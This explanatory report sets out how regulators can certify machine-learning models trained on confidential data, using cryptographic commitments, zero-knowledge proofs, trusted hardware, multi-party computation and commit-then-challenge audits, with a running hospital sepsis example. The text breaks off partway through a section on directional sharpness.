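# Certifying AI models trained on private or distributed data

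## What does it mean to certify a trained model?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to data. Hospitals, banks and insurers train such models on records that they cannot publish, then ask patients, customers and regulators to rely on the results. Certification is a common way of vouching for a product to people who cannot inspect it. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A model's certificate is a written statement that a named model has a named property, backed by either evidence that others can check or a body that takes responsibility for the statement.

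A certifier can test some models directly, much as a laboratory tests a crash helmet by breaking it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, lets a developer submit a model, computes some metrics on it and signs the result. The paper adds that under this arrangement the certifier cannot verify the make-up or origin of a dataset it is not allowed to see, how the model was trained, or whether a particular output came from that model.

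Those gaps are most of the problem when the records are confidential. The training data is the best evidence of how a model was made, but the law may forbid the developer to show it, or the developer may refuse because the data and the weights are trade secrets. Letting the outsider query the model is a poor substitute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) cites work arguing that evaluations based on queries alone can mislead because they give incomplete information about the flaws they find.

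Suppose five hospitals jointly train a model that flags sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from routine blood tests. No hospital lets its records leave the building. A company coordinates the training, keeps the finished model and sells it to other hospitals, and a regulator wants evidence about the model. The hospitals are the participants, and the company is the coordinator. The company is also the developer (the "prover" in cryptographic papers), because it holds the finished model and makes claims about it. The auditor (the "verifier") checks those claims, and may be the regulator or a laboratory that the regulator appoints. This case is harder than that of a single firm with a secret model, because the company has never seen the training records and so could not show them to the regulator.

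Post-training certification starts once all training, including any tuning, is over and the weights have stopped changing. AI companies use "post-training" differently, for the tuning that follows pretraining, a language model's first long phase of training. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this tuning as task-specific optimisation. In the usual sequence, set out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), the developer trains the model, the auditor evaluates it, and the model is deployed if it passes. If the company later tunes the sepsis model for a sixth hospital, the result is a new model that the old certificate does not cover.

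### Checking a claim and finding things out

Reuel and colleagues separate verification from assessment. In their example, finding out what data a model learned from is assessment, while confirming or refuting a developer's claim to have trained a given model on a given dataset is verification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard, similarly defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" by objective evidence, and treats the requirements as fixed before an audit begins.

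Certification rests on verification, so a certificate covers only the claims that were checked. If the regulator verifies that the sepsis model catches 85% of cases among adults, that doesn't show whether it works on newborns. A clinician who tries the model on odd cases might discover that it fails on newborns, but that is assessment, and it has to happen before anyone thinks of adding newborns to the requirement. Cryptographic methods are more restrictive still, because they can verify only claims that somebody can write down as a computation.

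The ISO/IEC standard also uses the term "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A regulator who wants to know whether the sepsis model will work next winter needs validation, and a verified score from last spring's test is only part of the evidence for that.

### Four kinds of claim

Some of the regulator's questions are about the model's behaviour, such as whether it catches the share of sepsis cases that the company advertises and whether it does about as well for women as for men. When people talk about testing a model, they usually have claims about behaviour in mind, and these are the easiest to state.

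Other claims are about training, meaning which data the developer used and what procedure it ran on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a claim can contain, including dataset versions, sampling rules, training scripts, software libraries, settings such as the learning rate, the type of chip, and a fingerprint of the training logs. An auditor cannot verify a training claim just by inspecting the dataset the developer presents because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, the developer may have trained on a different one.

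In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider it extremely difficult to verify even basic facts about a dataset from the trained model alone, partly because different sources overlap in content. They consider some facts impossible to verify by querying the model, such as whether patients consented to the use of their records.

The regulator also needs to know how much the model reveals about the people in its training data. A model can memorise a record without readily repeating it, as Shen and colleagues note, so an auditor who tries to extract records and fails has only weak evidence that they are safe. Privacy claims need separate treatment because a model that performs well, and that the company honestly trained on real patients' data, might still expose those patients.

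The final question is identity, meaning whether the model in use is the one that passed. A buyer who reaches a model over the internet sees only its answers. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, raise the possibility that the provider serves a version that is cheaper to run than the one the customer paid for, and the difference in quality may be hard to notice. The model can also change without fraud, because providers of large commercial models update them often, sometimes without notice.

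Researchers also divide the field in other ways. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts proofs by whether they concern training, testing or inference (running a finished model on a new input). Duddu and colleagues sort claims into those about datasets, models and single inferences. Neither scheme has a separate category for leakage. This omission is reasonable when the aim is to prove that a computation took place, but it would be serious for a model trained on patient records.

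### Showing something without showing the data

The simplest tool is the commitment. The developer feeds a message *m*, such as a model file or a dataset, into a public function together with a freshly drawn random number *ρ*, and publishes the short value that comes out:

com = Commit(*m*; *ρ*)

Luck and colleagues require a commitment to have two properties. It must leak nothing about the message *m* (hiding), and nobody with a feasible amount of computing may be able to open it to a different message (binding). Suppose one of the five hospitals wants to commit to its number of sepsis patients last year, 412. It can combine that number with a long random number and publish a hash of the two, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. Without the random number, an outsider could hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until the fingerprints matched. When the hospital later reveals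 both numbers, anyone can recompute the hash, so the hospital cannot claim that the count was 380. In the same way, a company that commits to its model before an audit cannot replace the model afterwards and still open the old commitment. Where the buyer receives the model file, hiding is unnecessary and a signed hash is enough. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses a signed hash to tie training claims to the exact bytes that the buyer downloads.

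A commitment fixes the hidden data but doesn't reveal its properties to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else about it. The ICO's *Privacy enhancing technologies* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a person who proves that she is over 18 without revealing her age.

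A standard classroom example shows how this is possible. Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Bob, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Bob hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time. This illustrates completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. This illustrates soundness, which means that a false statement almost never passes. The proof is also zero-knowledge because Bob never learns which ball is red.

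Peng and colleagues describe what goes into a proof of a model's test score. The computation takes the weights as a secret input, and the commitment, test cases and pass mark as public inputs. It first recomputes the commitment from the weights and checks that it matches the public one. It then runs the model on the test cases and compares the score with the pass mark. The auditor receives the score and a proof that these steps came out as claimed, without ever seeing the weights.

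Luck and colleagues ask for a stronger form of soundness, in which the prover must possess the hidden evidence. Balan and colleagues show why this matters with SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs. There are more 257-bit inputs than possible outputs, so two of those inputs must share a hash. Anyone can prove this without being able to name such a pair. Similarly, proof that a sepsis model with 85% sensitivity exists would be no use to the regulator. The company has to show that it holds such a model and that this is the model it committed to.

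A trusted execution environment (TEE) does the same job with hardware. It is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter, as long as the hardware is secure. An auditor can check what happened inside it through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code ran, and in some systems of the inputs and outputs too, using a key the owner cannot access. In the sepsis case, the regulator could write a test script and note its hash. The company would run the script inside a TEE in its own data centre and send back a signed statement containing the hash of the script, the hash of the model and the score. No one outside the company would see the model's weights, and if the script's hash matched the one the regulator noted, the regulator would know that its test ran unaltered.

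Chantasantitam and colleagues distinguish this from older practice. Traditional remote attestation shows that a machine has the correct software and settings. In property attestation, the auditor checks some property of the set-up by comparing the signed measurements with reference values from a trusted authority. The ICO warns that either way the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the signature depends on the manufacturer's keys. Standards bodies use "attestation" differently. For the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), it means issuing a statement, after a review, that someone has demonstrated conformity. Such a statement carries no legal guarantee by itself.

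Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, treat TEEs and cryptographic proofs as two versions of the same thing, since both can certify that an output came from running a specific program on a specific input. They add that proving where data came from does not prove that the data are correct. If a hospital's laboratory mislabelled a tenth of its sepsis cases, a model could be trained on those errors and still have a valid proof that it was trained on the hospital's records. Duddu and colleagues therefore rely on certificates from outside bodies that the auditor already trusts to establish facts such as the origin of data. Consent and correct labelling can probably be certified only in this way.

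Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In an example from the ICO, three organisations want to know their average spending. A spent £10,000 and splits this figure into shares of £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000, keeping the first and giving the second to B and the third to C. B (£15,000) and C (£20,000) do the same with their own figures. Each party then adds up the shares it holds, which gives £14,000, £13,000 and £18,000. These sum to £45,000, so the average is £15,000, and no party has disclosed its own spending. This simplified version still leaks some information, because B can tell that A spent at least £2,000. Real protocols prevent this by drawing the shares at random from a range of numbers that wraps around like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the original figure.

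An auditor and a developer could use MPC to score a secret model on secret test cases, but the result mainly convinces those who took part. Duddu and colleagues also object that using MPC to check a claim about training requires retraining the model for every verification.

The five hospitals would train the model through federated learning. In each round, the company sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' data and returns only the resulting changes to the weights. The company averages the changes, applies the average to the model and sends out the new version. For example, if a weight is 0.50 and the hospitals return changes of +0.04, +0.02, −0.01, +0.03 and +0.02, the average is +0.02 and the weight becomes 0.52. Real training repeats this for every weight over many rounds, and often counts larger hospitals' changes more heavily in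 the average.

Federated learning leaves the records where they are, but the ICO warns that the updates can still expose information about them. Peng and colleagues rate its capacity for verification as "none", since nothing in the basic procedure shows that a hospital trained honestly or that the company averaged the updates correctly. They give the same rating to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training, because the method includes no proof that the developer applied it. They rate TEEs and MPC "limited" and zero-knowledge proofs "strong", with moderate to high computing overhead. Keeping data private doesn't prove anything about them, and the regulator needs both privacy and proof for every row of the table.

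| Claim | Queries to the model | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE attestation | MPC | Documents and signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour:** it catches the advertised share of sepsis cases | Direct measurement on the auditor's cases | Score of the committed model on stated test cases | Signed score, with hashes of the test and the model | Score with model and test cases both hidden, for those taking part | The developer's own test report |
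| **Training:** it came from the five hospitals' records by the agreed procedure | Weak hints that a record was in the data; nothing on consent | The committed data and stated procedure produced this model | Signed hashes of code, data and resulting model | Possible, by repeating the training for each check | Signed records of data, code and settings; the only evidence of consent |
| **Leakage:** it does not give patients away | Attempts to extract or recognise records; failure is weak evidence | The training included a stated privacy protection | The code that ran included a stated privacy protection | None: it hides inputs, but does not limit what the result reveals | A description of the protections |
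| **Identity:** the model in use is the certified one | Comparison with known answers; similar versions may pass | This answer came from the committed model | Signed model hash to accompany each answer | Possible, for those taking part | Signed hash, if the user holds the model file |

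## How can an outsider check the behaviour of a model it may not inspect?

Suppose the company claims that its sepsis model catches at least 90% of cases, and the regulator wants to test this without receiving the weights. The regulator could send the company some patients' blood results and mark the answers, but the company could get those answers from a doctor or from a better model than the one it sells. If the company knows the test cases in advance, it could also train the model on them, and a high score would then be little evidence of how well the model detects sepsis in other patients.

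A commit-then-challenge audit prevents this by fixing the order of events. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the procedure for language models. For the sepsis model it would go like this:

1. The regulator fixes the measure (the share of sepsis cases that the model flags) and the pass mark.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its weights. The network's design, such as the number and type of its layers, is public.
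3. The regulator reveals the test cases.
4. The company runs the committed model on them and returns the score, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce it.
5. The regulator checks the proof and compares the score with the pass mark.

The commitment stops the company from switching to a better model at step 4 or tuning the old one on the cases it has just seen. Committing first only helps if the cases were secret until step 3. A regulator gains nothing by using a well-known public benchmark, because the company may have trained on it months earlier. Each audit also needs a new set of cases, since the company could train on the old ones after seeing them.

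### One formula for accuracy, fairness and loss

Liang and colleagues write the score as

v = L(f(S))

where f is the committed model, S is the audit data and L is the measure, which turns the model's outputs into one number. If S holds 1,000 patients who had sepsis and the model flags 920 of them, L counts the hits and v is 0.92.

For a fairness check, the regulator splits S into women (S₀) and men (S₁) and takes the difference, v = L(f(S₀)) − L(f(S₁)). If the model catches 90% of cases among women and 94% among men, v is −0.04. The protocol allows for a lower and an upper limit on v, so the regulator could accept anything between −0.05 and 0.05. A model that is equally bad for both groups would pass this check, so the regulator also has to test accuracy separately.

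The usual measure for a language model is its loss on a chosen text. The loss is the sum of −ln p over the text's tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. A lower loss is better, although a very low loss on one passage can be a sign that the model has memorised it.

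Choosing the band for a loss is harder than for an accuracy, because nobody has an intuition for what a good loss is. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text cut the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so an auditor could tell the two models apart. The training also raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63, which an auditor who measured only biomedical text would have missed. Liang and colleagues add that each new task needs its own calibration data.

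### How many test cases are enough?

A model that truly catches 88% of sepsis cases might catch 92% of a small sample by luck. Hoeffding's bound limits how often this happens. If the test cases are independent random draws from the patients whom the claim is about, the chance that the observed rate exceeds the true rate by e or more is at most exp(−2ne²), where n is the number of cases. Setting this equal to an allowed error probability d and solving for n gives

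n = ln(1/d) / (2e²)

If the regulator observes 92% and wants to certify "at least 90%", the margin e is 0.02. For 95% confidence, d is 0.05, and n is 2.996 / 0.0008, or about 3,745 cases. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples the number of cases, to 14,979.

These must be patients who had sepsis, because patients without it can't be missed cases. A hospital with 412 sepsis patients a year would need nine years of records.

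Pooling cases from all five hospitals can hide a failure at one of them. If the model catches 95% of cases at four hospitals and 80% at the fifth, the pooled rate is still 92%. If the regulator instead publishes a result for each hospital and wants 95% confidence that all five results are correct, it has to divide the 5% chance of error among them. With d at 0.01, each hospital then needs about 5,757 cases. A single certificate, issued only if the model passes at every hospital, needs only 3,745 cases per hospital, because it can be wrong only if the model passes by luck at a hospital where it falls short.

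Hoeffding's bound is safe but calls for more cases than needed, because it allows for a true rate near 50%, where samples vary most. For a rate near 90%, the usual normal approximation gives about 610 cases instead of 3,745, and about 1,220 instead of 5,757. In the film recommender audit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the bound called for 600 samples to estimate a film's rank to within 5 percentage points, but the actual error was 1.1 points.

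The company should also want a model comfortably above the pass mark, because one that truly catches 92% of cases will score below 92% about half the time.

### What the proof contains

In zkLLMPoT, the developer proves that v = L(f(S)) holds for the weights it committed to. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but the statement being proved includes neither the training data nor the training procedure, so a company that had bought or stolen its model could produce the same proof.

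Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers, so the developer first multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.2374 becomes 237. The proof then represents the network as a chain of matrix products and nonlinear functions.

A matrix product consists of many sums, and a protocol called sumcheck lets the auditor check a sum without adding up the numbers itself. Suppose the company claims that four hidden numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 4, add up to 14. The company writes them as one formula, g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y, which gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

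- The company adds up the formula over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g₁(x) = 8 − 2x. The regulator checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
- The regulator picks a random x, say 7, so the company now has to defend the value g₁(7) = −6. It sends g₂(y) = g(7, y) = 2y − 4, and the regulator checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −4 − 2 = −6.
- The regulator picks a random y, say 10, which gives g₂(10) = 16. It then needs one value of the original formula, g(7, 10) = 3 − 7 + 20 = 16, and the company has to prove that this value agrees with its commitment.

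If the company had claimed a total of 15, it would have had to send a false g₁. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so at a random x from an enormous range, the false g₁ almost certainly gives a false value. The company then has to prove that value in the next round, where the same thing happens, and so on until the last value fails to match the commitment. A sum of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds. In a real matrix product, the formulas are quadratic, and the company adds random masks so that the formulas reveal nothing about the weights.

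Nonlinear functions, such as exponentials, need a different method. The auditor computes a public table of rounded inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is a row of that table. It merges each pair into one number, s = input + r × output, with a random r, and does the same to each row of the table to get t. It then proves that, for a random β,

Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

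where mⱼ is the number of times the developer used row j. A pair from outside the table would put a term on the left that nothing on the right could match, except by a fluke. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can handle them.

Softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into proportions, is the slowest step to prove. A single table covering every possible input would be huge, so zkLLMPoT splits the input into digits and uses a small table for each, much as e^−3.72 = e^−3 × e^−0.7 × e^−0.02. Even so, softmax takes 56 to 64% of the proving time in the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights).

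The auditor checks the model's computation layer by layer, from the last to the first. Each step reduces a claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. This continues until the only claims left to check are about the public test cases and the committed weights. Liang and colleagues estimate that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false score has about a 1 in 2¹²⁷ chance of being accepted.

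### How long the proofs take

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues built a system that works with any standard neural network, but they call it extremely slow. It makes one proof per test case and bundles the proofs with a hash of the weights. A network with 3,600 parameters took 0.3 seconds per proof. A version of nanoGPT, a small language model, with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds per token.

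For zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues report that generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Checking a proof takes under half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are about 17 to 20 MiB. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer does this only once and can reuse the commitment in later audits.

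These figures are best read as estimates of what a full system would need, because nobody timed a complete proof. Liang and colleagues benchmarked each type of operator separately on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using synthetic data of the right dimensions, and added up the times according to how often each model uses each operator. They interpolated some of the times for nonlinear functions. The totals include only the operators they covered, on a single sequence of 512 tokens.

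Other systems do have end-to-end proving times. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that *zkLLM*, an earlier system whose GPU code zkLLMPoT partly reuses, took 388.3 seconds to prove an entire inference by Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights. At one proof per case, that is little more than five audits of 3,745 cases.

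FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. By default, it checks only one token per window of 1,024, the model's most likely next token. That is too little to certify a long reply, but it suits a test in which every answer is a single letter or a yes or no.

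The table multiplies these times by the 3,745 cases from the sepsis example, assuming one proof per case on one machine. The hardware differs from row to row.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time per proof | Time for 3,745 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Network with 3,600 parameters | One case | 0.3 s | 19 minutes |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 s | 121 days |
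| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | A whole inference | 388 s | 17 days |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Benchmarked operators, 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 43–61 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | Benchmarked operators, 512 tokens | 131 s | 5.7 days |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | All layers, 4,096 tokens, weights not fully hidden | 92.5 s | 4 days |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token window | 9.2 s | 9.6 hours |

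A sepsis model that reads routine blood tests is probably closest to the first row, so the regulator could have its proof within an hour. For large language models, the proof can take a few days, which is tolerable when each version is audited only once. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampling for constant streams of outputs, and trusted hardware where the auditor trusts the chip.

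A bigger problem for large models is that the proof covers the rounded, whole-number copy. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that commercial services run their models in floating-point arithmetic, and that the two versions diverge on long texts. Solberg found that Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The damage was smaller on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, where the copies of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. But a 1.7-point gap would use up most of the 2-point margin in the sepsis example. The clean solution is to deploy the copy that passed the audit, which should be easy for a small medical model but is a real sacrifice for a company that sells a large one.

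### An earlier and broader audit

ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, covers more than zkLLMPoT because its audits can use the training data as well as the weights. In the first phase, the developer commits to its dataset, trains the model in an order set by public random numbers, and proves each training step. In the second, anyone can propose an audit function F(data, weights), and the developer publishes the result with a proof. Because F takes the training data as input, an auditor can ask whether a copyrighted image was in the dataset, a question that no choice of L in v = L(f(S)) could answer.

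The audits were cheap. Estimating a film's rank in the recommender cost $0.42 for a 5-point margin and $10.59 for a 1-point margin, and a copyright check on 1,020 flower images cost $108. Proving training was more expensive. To find out how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs or settings, the developer had to prove two training runs, which cost $8,456 in total. For an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds.

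Liang and colleagues compare their 41 to 59 seconds with that figure and conclude that zkLLMPoT is more efficient. It is faster mostly because it leaves out training, so zkLLM and Sable are fairer comparisons.

ZkAudit reveals the network's design and does not protect against tampering with the data before the commitment. South and colleagues' system also reveals the general type of network. If the model's developer publishes the whole bundle of proofs, anyone can see the model's answer to every test case, and a competitor could use those answers to train a copy. The developer can instead add a proof that combines the answers into one score. This keeps the answers hidden, but nobody can later check whether the errors fell mostly on one group, so a regulator that might want such a breakdown has to ask for it before the audit.

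### When the test cases are confidential too

In a commit-then-challenge audit, the company sees every test case. This is fine for exam questions, but the sepsis cases are patients' records. The hospitals wouldn't send them to the company for training and may not for testing either. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help, because whoever makes the proof needs both the weights and the cases.

One answer is to send the model to the data. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes MedPerf, an open framework for federated evaluation, in which hospitals test a model on their own records. The creators of a benchmark package the data preparation, reference models and metrics as containers, which are software bundles that run the same way on different machines. After an administrator approves the benchmark, each hospital runs it locally. MedPerf has no complete system for translating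 between hospitals' formats, so if one hospital records lactate in mmol/L and another in mg/dL, somebody has to write the conversion for that benchmark.

Under this arrangement, the company has to trust the hospitals with its model, and the regulator has to trust the hospitals' reports. The regulator's trust matters in the sepsis case because the five hospitals helped train the model and may want it to pass.

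*MedBench v4* (2025), a testing platform for Chinese medical AI, leaves the model with its developer. The platform either sends the model randomised questions or lets the developer download the questions and upload the answers. The correct answers never leave the platform, but the developer still sees the questions, and neither method proves which model answered them.

Secure multi-party computation could hide both the model and the records. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that it suits audits, because the more efficient protocols assume that everyone follows the rules, and those that tolerate cheating need enormous bandwidth. They estimate that training an eight-layer image network would generate 5 petabytes of traffic, at a cost of $450,000. Their objection is weaker for testing, which only has to run the finished model once per case. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving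 Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, argue that methods for running a language model privately can also provide an efficient check that the right model ran. A trusted execution environment is another option, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes safety benchmarks that run inside one.

| Arrangement | What the company learns | What the hospitals learn | What the regulator takes on trust |
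|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-then-challenge with a zero-knowledge proof | The test cases and the score | The score, if published | That the test cases are genuine and typical |
| Hosted test, as in MedBench v4 | The questions, but not the correct answers | The score, if published | That the answers came from the named model |
| Federated evaluation, as in MedPerf | The scores | The model, and its outputs on their own patients | That each hospital ran the right model on typical records and reported honestly |
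| Secure multi-party computation | The score | The score | That the hospitals supplied genuine records and the company its real model |

The hospitals could also make the proofs themselves. The company would give each hospital the committed model, and the hospital would commit to its full list of sepsis patients before the regulator picked entries at random. The hospital would then prove the model's score on the selected patients without their records leaving the hospital. The hospital couldn't pick easy cases after seeing the model's results, but it could still leave difficult patients off the list before committing to it.

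## When does a passed audit hold for new data?

A zero-knowledge proof of a test score covers only the cases in the test. The regulator wants to know how the model will perform on patients it has not seen, which requires a statistical argument as well as the cryptography. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model audited without such an argument passed with over 99% accuracy but then scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same source, even though the commitments and proofs were sound.

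These experiments broke the assumption that the audit data are independent of the model. The developer knew some or all of the audit cases before committing to a model, and had a reason to want a bad one, like an insurer that saves money by denying claims. Luck and colleagues tried this on six standard datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime, mostly with audits of 1,000 records. Models that looked almost perfectly fair between men and women in the audit were almost as unfair as possible afterwards. The effect was weaker in neural networks, where one set of runs averaged 89% in the audit and 70% on new data. The formal proof that the deception works covers only decision trees.

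Adding a proof of training would not have exposed the problem, because the developer did run the stated procedure on the dataset it had committed to, and the fault was in that dataset. Two standard statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit data also did not detect the problem.

Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as described. Two of these certify fairness on data that the developer supplies, and the third certifies privacy-protecting training without any test set, so testing on fresh cases can't fix it. Three more schemes don't specify when the developer sees the test data, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable too.

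The other three schemes resist the attack. In a 2022 design by Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to its model and the client commits to its test set before the client reveals any cases. FairProof issues a separate fairness certificate for each client's query, so there is no test set to learn. OATH keeps checking fairness on the queries clients send after deployment. But all three give guarantees only for the cases they checked.

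### Drawing the cases after the commitment

The commit-then-challenge order, which Luck and colleagues call commit-sample-prove, fixes this problem. They add a definition of what an audit should guarantee about the whole population of cases, and they prove that this order provides that guarantee.

Suppose the regulator wants a sepsis model that misses at most a share t of cases, and allows a slack of δ for sampling error. The audit passes a model if its observed miss rate is at most t + δ. Two parts of the definition, binding and zero knowledge, carry over from the commitment and the proof. The other two limit the audit's errors:

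- Completeness: a model whose true miss rate is at most t passes, except with a small probability.
- Relaxed soundness: a model whose true miss rate is above t + 2δ fails with high probability, even if the developer cheats.

Soundness must be relaxed because no finite sample can separate a model that misses 8% of cases from one that misses 8.01%. With t at 8% and δ at 1 percentage point, the pass line is 9%, and the regulator can be confident that a passing model misses no more than 10%. A model that misses between 8% and 10% may pass or fail.

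By Hoeffding's bound, the chance of wrongly failing a good model, or of wrongly passing a bad one, is at most 2exp(−2nδ²) for n cases. Luck and colleagues calculate that 40,000 cases keep the chance of either mistake below 0.1% when δ is 1 point, as do 10,000 when δ is 2 points. A fairness check compares two groups, and both have sampling error, so the pass line moves to t + 2δ and the guarantee loosens to t + 4δ.

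The proof requires the company to commit to its model before seeing the audit cases, because Hoeffding's bound applies only to a model chosen independently of the sample. The cases are then random with respect to the model, so a bad model can pass only by luck. If the company saw the cases first, the bound would guarantee nothing, since a model that had merely memorised the 3,745 answers would score 100%.

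Ordinary commitments complicate this, because a second way to open one may exist even if nobody can feasibly find it. Luck and colleagues therefore use an extractor, a hypothetical algorithm that recovers the hidden model from any developer who can produce convincing proofs. They run it on one random set of cases, rewind the developer to just after the commitment, and run it again on a new set. If both runs yield the same model, that model was fixed before the second set was drawn and still passed on it, which a bad model rarely does. If the runs yield different models, the developer has opened one commitment in two ways, which the commitment's binding property makes infeasible. The chance of accepting a bad model is therefore about the false-pass rate plus the proof system's small error.

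The audit cases also have to be independent of the training data, and picking them after the company commits to its model doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the hospitals list all their sepsis patients and the regulator then picks from the list at random. If half of the listed patients were in the training data, and the model catches 98% of those but 86% of new patients, it will catch about 92% in the audit. A certificate for "at least 90%" would then be false for future patients, even though nobody cheated. The simplest remedy is to list only patients admitted after the commitment.

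The regulator also has to count failed attempts. If each audit gives a bad model a 5% chance of passing, a company that submits 14 bad models has a 51% chance that at least one passes, even if every audit uses fresh cases. If the chance per audit is 0.1%, the company would need to submit about a hundred bad models to have a 10% chance that at least one passes.

### Who pays for fresh cases?

Luck and colleagues conclude that audits with public or reused test data are unlikely to be secure, so each audit needs fresh cases. In medicine, collecting enough of them can take years. If the five hospitals each see 412 sepsis patients a year, they produce 2,060 cases together. At that rate, the 3,745 cases needed for a two-point margin at 95% confidence would take nearly two years to collect, and 40,000 would take 19. The normal approximation cuts the larger figure to about 8,600, which would still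 take four years. The company can train its next model on the used cases if the hospitals agree.

Luck and colleagues suggest three ways to live with this, and leave the comparison of their costs to future work:

- The auditor can keep gathering new cases. Hospital staff would have to extract the records and doctors would have to confirm each diagnosis, while most of the profit would go to the company.
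- The auditor can hide the cases from the developer with secure multi-party computation. That makes reuse safer, although each published score still gives the developer a little information about the cases.
- The audit can continue after deployment on real queries. This supplies fresh cases at little extra cost, but for accuracy somebody still has to supply the right answers, and a bad model treats real patients until the audit catches it.

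Somebody has to pay the hospitals for the first of these. If the company pays them directly, they have a reason to please it, as the five hospitals that helped train the model already do. It would probably be safer for the regulator to collect an audit fee and spend it on cases from other hospitals. In Kang and colleagues' design, both sides deposit money before the test. The developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised, and otherwise the client pays.

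### A certificate without test cases

If fresh cases are so scarce, it would help to tell from the model itself whether it will do well on new data. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) propose doing this by estimating the generalisation gap, the model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. A small gap means that the training results carry over to new data.

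Their starting point is the shape of the training loss. Think of the weights as a position in a landscape and the loss as the height there. Training ends in a valley. In a wide valley, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, while in a narrow one they raise it steeply. Earlier research found that models in wide valleys tend to do better on new data. The usual measure, sharpness, is the largest rise in loss within a small distance ρ of the final weights w:

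sharpness = max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all changes ε of size at most ρ

This is one measurement at one point, so it can miss a steep drop just outside the distance ρ. It also averages over the whole dataset. If one record pulls a weight up with a force of 10 and another pulls it down just as hard, the average pull is zero and the spot looks flat, even though the model fits neither record stably.

Directional sharpness instead tests how the model reacts to a series of pushes:

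1. A public random seed selects a small batch of training records, such as 8 or 16.
2. The developer computes the loss L on that batch, and the sharpness s from how steep the loss is there.
3. It changes the weights by one step of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for wide valleys.
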